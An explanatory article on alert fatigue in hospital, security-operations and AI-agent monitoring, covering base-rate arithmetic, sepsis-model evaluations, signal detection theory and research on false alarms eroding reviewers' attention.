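# Alert fatigue in AI-assisted monitoring, and human-AI teaming as a remedy

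## What alert fatigue is

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts among people who receive many of them, most of them unhelpful. An alert is a message that prompts a person to check something or make a decision. It comes from a monitor, which may be a simple rule, a statistical model or an AI system. The monitor checks a stream of events, such as drug orders in a hospital, logins on a company's network or commands that an AI agent is about to run. The reviewer is the person who judges the alert, such as a clinician, a security analyst or a software developer.

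Most of the research is clinical, and clinicians have not settled on one definition. The National Library of Medicine's *Alert Fatigue, Health Personnel*, an entry in the thesaurus used to index medical papers, classes it as a kind of mental fatigue. A US government glossary entry, the eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alert fatigue* (2024), defines it by behaviour, saying that clinicians who receive too many alerts start to override or ignore further ones without attending to them. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, include both the behaviour and the change in thinking behind it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, meaning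 a stated test for whether alert fatigue is present. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained drop from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, which can include dismissing an alert, since many dismissed alerts deserved it.

### Two alerts, from event to action

A junior doctor on a ward orders an antibiotic for a patient who already takes a blood thinner. The ordering software checks the new order against the patient's record and a database of dangerous combinations, as Kordek (2013) describes in *Alert Fatigue by Other Names*. The pair is in the database, so a warning opens over the order screen. The doctor has to notice the warning, read it, judge whether the risk applies to this patient, and then change the order or override the alert. Overriding an alert means dismissing it without doing what it advises, which may be right or wrong. Some systems require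 a reason first. In the studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this before". Kordek notes that many systems accept a single typed space as a reason.

An alert needs a doctor's attention only once it appears on screen, and that attention can fail at any point afterwards. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). The doctors described failures at every stage. Some alerts went unseen because they had become "part of the furniture". Doctors recognised others by title or colour and cancelled them without reading to the end. One doctor described reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards remembering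 only that it was irrelevant, not which drugs it named. Other doctors clicked through alerts by habit. A few instead complained that working out what an alert meant took too much effort.

An alert takes a longer path in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Suppose an account copies several thousand files from a server at three in the morning. Detection software matches the copying to a rule for data theft and raises an alert, which a central system adds to a queue with the alerts from every other tool. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. A tier 1 analyst makes the first judgement, tier 2 investigates whatever tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensic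 work. The tier 1 analyst looks up who owns the account, what the machine normally does and whether anyone scheduled the job, and finds that the copying was a new backup. The rule worked as intended, but the organisation accepts the activity, so the alert is a benign trigger. The analyst closes it after a few minutes, and the backup triggers it again the next night.

Alerts interrupt doctors during other tasks, whereas analysts' main task is to work through a queue of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts write rules to silence whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign.

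### The measures

A monitor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so a two-by-two table is enough to describe its accuracy. The numbers here are invented for a monitor that watches 10,000 events.

| | Real case | Harmless event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are real cases, here 1% (100 of 10,000). The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, here 90% (90 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alert, here 5% (495 of 9,900). Precision, known in medicine as positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are real, here about 15% (90 of 585). The false alarm share is the share of alerts that are false, here the remaining 85%.

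People often confuse the false positive rate with the false alarm share. Both divide the same 495 false alerts, the first by all harmless events and the second by all alerts. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 5% to a team that will find 85% of its alerts false. Some papers add to the confusion by calling the false alarm share the "false alarm rate". The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has estimated that 85% to 99% of medical device alarms need no clinical intervention, according to ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013). This is a share of alarms and doesn't measure how often a healthy patient sets one off. Ndichu and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious, which measures the analyst's errors rather than the monitor's.

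The reviewer normally sees only the top row of the table, so the monitor's precision is the base rate for the reviewer's task. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst there who judged 100 alerts a day would see a real one about once every 100 working days.

All these figures depend on what counts as a true alert. Kordek asked an online group of specialists in medical computing what makes an alert true and received more than a dozen answers. One was to compare the alert with an agreed reference, such as a national database of drug interactions. Another was that an interruption is probably justified if, without computers, a colleague would have knocked on the examination room door to pass on the same information. The antibiotic warning passes the first test but may fail the second if the patient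 has taken the same pair of drugs before without trouble. Two hospitals with identical software could report quite different shares of false alarms just because they define a true alert differently.

### How well a reviewer judges

Reviewers make errors of their own, and psychologists describe them with signal detection theory. The theory separates how well a person can tell real from false from how much evidence the person wants before saying "real". Take a set of alerts whose true status is known. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of real alerts that the reviewer calls real, and let F be the share of harmless alerts that the reviewer also calls real. (Signal detection texts call F the false alarm rate. It is a false positive rate, applied to the reviewer.) Then

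d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The model behind the formulas assumes that every alert gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, that this amount follows one bell curve for real alerts and another of equal width for harmless ones, and that the reviewer says "real" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The distance between the two curves is d′. At zero the reviewer is guessing. The position of the cut-off is the criterion, c, and a higher c means that the reviewer wants more evidence.

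Suppose a new analyst catches 90% of real alerts and wrongly calls 20% of harmless ones real. This gives a d′ of 2.12 and a criterion of −0.22. Some months later, the same analyst catches only 70% of real alerts. If the analyst now calls just 5.5% of harmless alerts real, d′ is still 2.12 but the criterion has risen to 0.54. The analyst can still tell real alerts from harmless ones as well as before, but needs much stronger evidence to call an alert real. If the analyst instead calls 47% of harmless alerts real, the criterion is still −0.22 but d′ has dropped to 0.60, which means the analyst can barely tell real alerts from harmless ones. The hit rate is 70% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Ordinary work does not reveal the hit and false-alarm rates either, because nobody learns whether most dismissed alerts were real. One way around this is the seeded test, in which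 an organisation places a known bad case among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer catches it.

A sensible reviewer should want more evidence when real cases are rare or when chasing a false one is expensive, so a stricter criterion is not necessarily a fault. Kordek reports that people in experiments do become stricter under these conditions, though usually by less than would be optimal. He also asks whether a doctor whose criterion has risen almost to infinity is calculating rationally or suffering from alert fatigue. The answer depends on how much harm a missed case does and whether the doctor still responds to the alerts that deserve a response, and the two formulas are not enough to determine it.

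### Overload, tiredness, burnout and justified dismissal

Overload means that more alerts arrive than anyone can handle with care. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, a paper on prescribing alerts, treats overload as a burden that may result in alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, observe that people use "alert fatigue" for two mechanisms. In one, people receive too much information to have time to pick out what is relevant. In the other, which they call desensitisation, an alert loses its effect through repetition. Cutting uninformative alerts may help with the first mechanism, and retiring old alerts or changing how they look may help with the second.

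Ancker and colleagues analysed data from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so busyness did not explain differences in acceptance. But acceptance was 30% less likely with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which counts against desensitisation, although Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Acceptance is an imperfect measure here because the data do not show which reminders the clinicians should have accepted.

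In security, the distinction between overload and fatigue is even less clear. Ndichu and colleagues hold that alert fatigue emerges when any one of three measures exceeds what a site will tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the analysts' false positive rate, or the drop in their accuracy over a shift. By the first measure, an understaffed team has alert fatigue even if its analysts are fully attentive. That problem is better described as overload, which hiring more analysts would fix.

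Tiredness comes from lost sleep and long hours, and rest relieves it. It can make alert fatigue worse, and one doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed admitted to dismissing more alerts when emotionally drained. But a rested doctor can also click through warnings by habit, and many of those interviewed did not feel fatigued by the alerts they dismissed fastest. Burnout is broader than alert fatigue and involves lasting exhaustion and detachment from the job as a whole. Heavy alert loads may contribute to it, but so can staffing, pay and management. An analyst may stop reading alerts long before burning out.

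Justified dismissal causes the most trouble in practice because it looks the same as alert fatigue from outside. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Rates this high can include many justified overrides, so they don't prove fatigue, though readers often treat them as proof. Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the experts who checked the overrides judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The second range is so wide that it probably reflects differences between hospitals' alerts and between the experts' criteria as much as differences between doctors. In a study Kordek describes, clinicians overrode 80% of alerts. In a sample of those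 overrides, 6% of cases involved harm from a drug, and physician reviewers judged every one of these harms unpreventable and the override clinically justifiable.

Ray and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish alert fatigue from misjudgment or poor alert design. If clinicians override all types of alert at similarly high rates, whatever their relevance, fatigue is a plausible cause. If they wrongly override one type but respond sensibly to the others, they may be misjudging that risk, or the alert may be badly designed. Making that alert fire less often would then not address the cause and could hide real dangers. How to turn such comparisons into a reliable measure is still disputed.

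### From hospital alarms to AI agents

The problem of alert fatigue is older than the term. Engineers in nuclear power and combat aviation discussed it first, according to Kordek, and researchers in anaesthesia and intensive care called it "alarm fatigue" before anyone raised it as a problem in electronic health records. Psychologists called the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In 2001 Peterson and Bates applied "alert fatigue" to prescribing, warning that doctors and pharmacists who received too many alerts would ignore the important ones along with the rest.

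Bedside alarms drew wide official attention in April 2013, when the Joint Commission sent *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) to accredited hospitals. ECRI (2013) reported that the Commission's database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. The Commission considered such events underreported. Researchers still keep the literature on alarms partly separate from the literature on alerts. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, reserve "alert" for a message that software generates from a rule, an order or a prediction, and "alarm" for a signal from a device attached to a patient. Replacing a loose electrode can fix the alarms it causes, but there is no equivalent repair for a drug warning that is correct yet useless.

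Security teams have the same problem in intrusion detection, where attacks are rare and harmless traffic is enormous, and they now also call it alert fatigue. AI agents have since added another kind of alert, the permission prompt. Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a developer, stop before a risky step, such as deleting files, until the developer reviews the prompt and gives permission. If nearly every prompt concerns a harmless step, the developer has the same reason as the doctor to click without reading. In all three settings, the effortless response lets the event go ahead: the doctor's order stands, the copying continues, and the agent runs its command.

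### Three forms of AI help

AI can also help judge alerts. *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024), a framework for SOCs and similar settings, distinguishes three ways of doing so. In automation, the AI system decides without a person. It might recognise the nightly backup and close the alert, which is suppression if it happens before anyone sees the alert. In augmentation, a person decides with help from the AI system, which might attach the account's history and a recommendation to the alert. Passing a case to a person in this way, instead of deciding it, is called deferral. Collaboration is for cases that the person cannot resolve even with that information. The analyst and the AI system work through the logs and threat reports together, each step depending on the last, until the analyst has enough evidence to decide. Human-AI teaming is the general name for designs in which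 AI and people divide or share the judging of cases and the division can change from case to case. Such designs can reduce the number of alerts that reach a person, or the effort each one takes. They also create a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgement without enough checking, because an analyst who has stopped reading alerts may also stop reading the recommendations attached to them.

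## Why accurate monitors still raise mostly false alarms

A monitor can classify 99.9% of events correctly and still raise alerts that are nearly all false. This happens when harmless events far outnumber real cases, because even a tiny error rate on the harmless events then produces more alerts than all the real cases do. The same arithmetic applies to a simple rule and to the most capable AI model. Organisations also often set their monitors to alert on weak evidence, and many alerts are correct but concern something that nobody needs to act on.

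### Bayes' rule applied to alerts

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Real cases that raise an alert make up a share b × d of all events. Harmless events that raise an alert make up a share (1 − b) × f. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives precision:

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alert given a real case into the chance of a real case given an alert. For the 10,000-event monitor in the previous section, it gives 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%, the same result as counting.

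Suppose a monitor watches 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are real attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless events. Each day it raises about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alerts are real. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them all takes 170 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The true alerts take up just over three of those hours. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. The monitor classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but one that never raised an alert would score even higher, at 99.998%.

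Dividing real alerts by false ones shows what would help:

real alerts / false alerts = [b / (1 − b)] × [d / f]

Raising the detection rate from 99% to its maximum of 100% leaves precision at about 2%. Even a rise from 50% to 100% would only double the ratio of true to false alerts, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate multiplies it by ten. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate in this example must fall from 0.1% to about 0.002%. The monitor would then raise about 40 alerts a day, which one analyst could judge in a single shift.

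People often overlook the base rate when they judge probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about a hundred healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

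### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detectors

Axelsson studied intrusion detectors, software that searches computer records for signs of an attack. He imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and users, where the computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records contain traces of an attack, the same base rate as in the example above.

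A detector that caught every attack at this site would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks at that rate, 58% of its alerts would still be real. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

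The acceptable false positive rate also depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. He judged that most operators would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false, even if they had time to check every alarm.

He then compared his requirement with published test results, using the most favorable figures. Detectors that flag anything unusual had false positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close to the requirement, including the best one in an evaluation funded by the US military. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and its detectors caught far fewer attacks of kinds that were new to them.

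Those test results are too old to describe current detectors. The formula still holds, but the target of 1 in 100,000 depends on assumptions about traffic and attacks that Axelsson called subjective. An intruder who works under a stolen identity may leave traces in far more than ten records, which would raise the base rate and relax the target. The number of false alerts also depends on how many records the detector judges at once. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that judges a million harmless records one by one raises 1,000 false alerts, while one that judges them in batches of ten raises 100. Axelsson expected base rates to fall further, since faster computers write more records and attacks were unlikely to multiply as quickly. More than two decades later, Ndichu and colleagues still regard the base-rate problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

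### The same arithmetic in sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's area under the curve as 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. The model raised alerts for nearly one patient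 in five. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Those figures describe the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released a second in 2022, and by August 2025 hospitals in 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. The second version was better at every site, with a precision of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

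Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at three Tufts hospitals in the Boston area in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Unlike the other four systems, Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, and its clinicians did not see the scores. In the table, the Tufts row comes from Tuttle and colleagues and the other rows come from Wong and colleagues. The false positive rate is one minus the reported specificity.

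| Health system | Base rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision per hospital visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |
| Tufts | 3.3% | 62% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alerts were more often right because the model wrongly flagged a far smaller share of its patients. Tuttle and colleagues found a sharper contrast between age groups. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but precision was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). The model wrongly flagged 32% of older patients without sepsis, compared with 0.8% of younger ones. It also caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger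 group, though that group's figures are uncertain because it had only 54 cases. Both comparisons fit Axelsson's argument that a high false positive rate can keep precision low even where real cases are relatively common.

### Why organisations choose low thresholds

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless events. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two sepsis models near opposite ends of this trade-off. One caught 26% of cases and flagged 2% of patients without sepsis, while the other caught 90% and flagged 36%. At the Tufts base rate, Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 31% for the first and 8% for the second. Researchers tested the models on different patients, so the comparison is only illustrative. Still, a hospital that used the second model to catch 90% of cases would get about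 12 false alerts for every true one.

A low threshold can be a sensible choice. Let M be the cost of missing a real case, A the cost of checking a false alarm, and p the chance that a given event is real. Staying silent costs pM on average, and raising an alert costs (1 − p)A. An alert is therefore worthwhile when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The monitor should raise alerts even for events that are almost 98% likely to be harmless. This calculation assumes that the only harm from a false alarm is the time spent checking it. If false alarms also make reviewers more likely to miss the next real case, they are worse than the calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

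The people who choose a threshold may also have less reason to avoid false alarms than the people who check the alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. They observe that vendors of security tools compete on detecting threats and pay less attention to false alarms. Interviewees complained about broad detection rules, which vendors write that way to keep matching malware as it changes. Analysts at SOCs that monitor other companies' networks for a fee tend to pass on anything suspicious, which Alahmadi and colleagues attribute to fear of fines and of looking incompetent. The customers then have to deal with the extra alerts.

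### Benign triggers

The "99%" in the title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. One survey respondent reported a single actual threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. Alahmadi and colleagues asked interviewees what they meant by a false positive and concluded that most of these alerts were benign triggers. In one common example, a rule correctly detects outdated versions of Java, a widely used programming platform, but many companies knowingly keep old versions running. At another SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and discovered that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

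A more accurate detector would not remove such alerts, because the detector is already right about what happened. It lacks information about the organisation, such as its working hours, its recent acquisitions or the software it has decided to tolerate. A rule that finds outdated Java may have a precision near 100% for that purpose but near zero for finding attacks.

Some alerts are hard to classify as true or false alarms. One customer apparently sold a folding table under the name "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The text matched the rule exactly, but nobody had issued a command. The analyst could not safely switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

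The interviews show how analysts think about these alerts, but the sample was small and recruited through managers, so it cannot show how common each kind is. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common each kind was at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre. They obtained 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and classified the 14.4 million from the last 20 months.

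| Type of alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% figure as confirmation of Axelsson's argument. It shows how rarely an alert corresponds to a successful attack, but detector errors only partly explain why the figure is so low. More than a quarter of the alerts concerned real attacks that failed, mostly scans of the network for weaknesses. Counting these as real cases puts precision at 27% or higher.

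Nearly half the alerts were benign triggers. About 2.7 million came from outside firms testing the centre's defences with its agreement. Another 2.6 million were mostly notices that logging had failed, unrelated to attacks. Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers identify benign triggers and counted only clear cases, so their true share may be higher. The unknown group could include unnoticed attacks.

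The 0.01% also depends mostly on one break-in in November 2021, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts about successful attacks. The attacker entered a server through a database account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Without that break-in, only 13 would remain, or about one in every million alerts. Real alerts therefore came in bursts rather than at a steady rate.

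Even with this many alerts, four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from users or other sources. Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from one SOC, particularly one whose network is partly open to researchers around the world. They also had no access to alerts from other tools, so the centre's total number of alerts was higher than their data show.

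### Repeated alerts and old news

A monitor that checks the same patient or computer repeatedly can raise many alerts about one situation. The Epic model scored patients every 15 minutes, so the median patient at Michigan received 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision fell to between 2% and 4%. A clinician would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis that soon. Many of the others were early warnings, and precision per score rose to between 13% and 26% when the researchers counted sepsis at any later point in the stay.

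Some alerts repeat because a patient's condition is abnormal but stable. Many UK hospitals use NEWS2, a score based on vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) point out in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* that a patient with a chronically high breathing rate can keep triggering high scores without getting worse. At their hospital in Wigan, NEWS2 at its emergency threshold predicted transfer to intensive care or death with 16% precision. Silencing repeat alerts can hide a true alert that follows a false one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the Epic model for eight hours after each alert, its area under the curve, with each score judged separately, fell from 62% to 53%.

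Other alerts are correct but arrive after the reviewer has noticed the problem. The Michigan researchers objected that Epic had trained the first version to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it. Wong and colleagues add that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score and then receive a sepsis alert. Counting such alerts as successes makes a monitor look more useful than it is. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened, and Michigan Medicine says this is why the team's figure was 63%, lower than Epic had reported.

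The second version did better on this point. Wong and colleagues compared the timing of its correct alerts with that of the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a blood test for lactate, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis. The median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. At Oregon Health & Science University the median was 3.4 hours, but at least a quarter of the correct alerts gave clinicians almost no warning.

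## How false alarms wear down a reviewer's attention

False alarms can make people worse at judging alerts in at least four ways. Reviewers may lose trust in the monitor, come to expect that every alert is harmless, lose concentration during a long watch, or have too little time to think about each alert. These problems often occur together, but they should follow different patterns. Distrust should grow with the share of past alerts that proved false. The expectation that alerts are harmless depends on how rare real cases are, whatever the reviewer thinks of the monitor. Concentration should improve after a break. Time pressure depends on the number of alerts per hour and would occur even if every alert were real.

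### Lost trust

People's responses to alarms weaken after repeated false ones. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he called. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a book on the effect, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, in 1984. People who lose trust in an alarm system respond to it more slowly and less often, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*.

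When James Bliss and other psychologists told operators that an alarm system was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, the operators responded to roughly the same share of its alarms, as Layman and Roden report in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). This habit, known as probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

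Matching does more damage when most alerts are false. The example monitor in the first section caught 90% of real cases with a precision of about 15%. If a reviewer investigated a random 15% of its alerts, the monitor and reviewer together would catch only about 14% of real cases. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, every alert is worth checking, because the 15% chance that an alert is real is well above the 2% threshold calculated in the previous section.

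However, people do not always respond to alarms at a rate that matches the alarms' reliability. When operators know that an alarm is unreliable and can check it, they investigate more often and take longer to respond. When they cannot check, they tend to either obey all alarms or ignore them all.

Distrust can also affect what people do when no alarm sounds. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. A doctor who overrides drug warnings without reading them has low compliance, but may still have high reliance and assume that an order without a warning is safe. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed cases only reliance, because each kind of error makes only one signal, the alert or its absence, less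 trustworthy.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two vary separately. In their experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, and telling when this happened required mental arithmetic. Some worked without help, and others had an aid that sounded an alarm when it detected such a failure. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure.

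| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 |

The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students who used it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet during the quiet periods they tracked the target much less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they kept checking the gauge anyway. False alarms had reduced their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms.

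These students were also the worst at telling real failures from harmless readings, with a d′ well below that of students who had no aid. But they responded to 93% of true alarms, almost as many as students with the perfect aid (96%). Most of their errors came from accepting 35% of the false alarms as real. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms can do harm, but not that they make people stop responding. Failures were also far more common in the experiment than they are in most monitoring jobs.

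Other experiments have found conflicting effects of false alarms on a person's remaining work. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. Frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the gauges and away from other tasks, which supports the finding about reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots also complied less with traffic alerts during a flight task as false alerts became more common, but their flying improved. Distrust leaves less attention for other work when a person responds by checking everything, but it may leave more when they ignore the alarm.

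Some hospital studies report that staff ignore alarms, but they rarely isolate lost trust as the reason. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, covers 48 studies of alerting, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some of them, staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline, and in others they switched alarms off. The alarms also interrupted nurses and added to their work, so either lost trust or overload could explain the response.

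### Rare targets

People also miss real cases because such cases are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The evidence comes mainly from visual search, in which people look through a series of images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers, who are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

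The main explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they want more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe an earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz, which found that rarity mostly changes this criterion, while people's ability to tell targets from other items stays about the same. Wolfe's account adds a second threshold, for how long people search before giving up, which drops when they rarely find anything.

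The criterion account predicts that false positives fall as misses rise, which is the usual pattern. Suppose that when half the images in Wolfe's experiment held a target, searchers wrongly reported one in 5% of the empty images (the 5% is invented). Catching 93% of targets then gives a d′ of 3.12 and a criterion of 0.08. If the share caught falls to 70% while d′ stays the same, the criterion must rise to 1.04 and wrong reports must fall to about 0.5%.

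Whether the stricter criterion is a mistake depends on costs. For a person who wants to minimise the total cost of errors, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c* = (1 / d′) × ln{ [(1 − p) / p] × (A / M) }

where p is the share of cases that are real, A is the cost of a false positive and M is the cost of a miss. With real cases at 1% and equal costs, c* is 1.47, so the searchers in the example were not strict enough. If a miss is 50 times as bad, c* drops to 0.22 and the same searchers were much too strict. An airport screener is in the second position, and so is an analyst looking for a serious attack.

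When real cases are rare, people may also get worse at recognising them. In an experiment by Varun Dutt and colleagues that Layman and Roden describe, participants learned to judge intrusion alerts from a set in which either 52% or 12% were real. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained on the 52% set caught more real alerts and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. A change in how readily people call an alert real cannot produce both improvements, so people who have seen few attacks may not know what one looks like.

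Much of the laboratory evidence depends on feedback. When researchers tell people after each image whether they were right, people learn that targets are rare and become stricter about reporting one. Without feedback, the effect is often smaller. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on images of immature blood cells in which people became stricter only when they received feedback. In some tasks where people sorted single items into categories, they instead broadened their idea of the target as examples became scarce.

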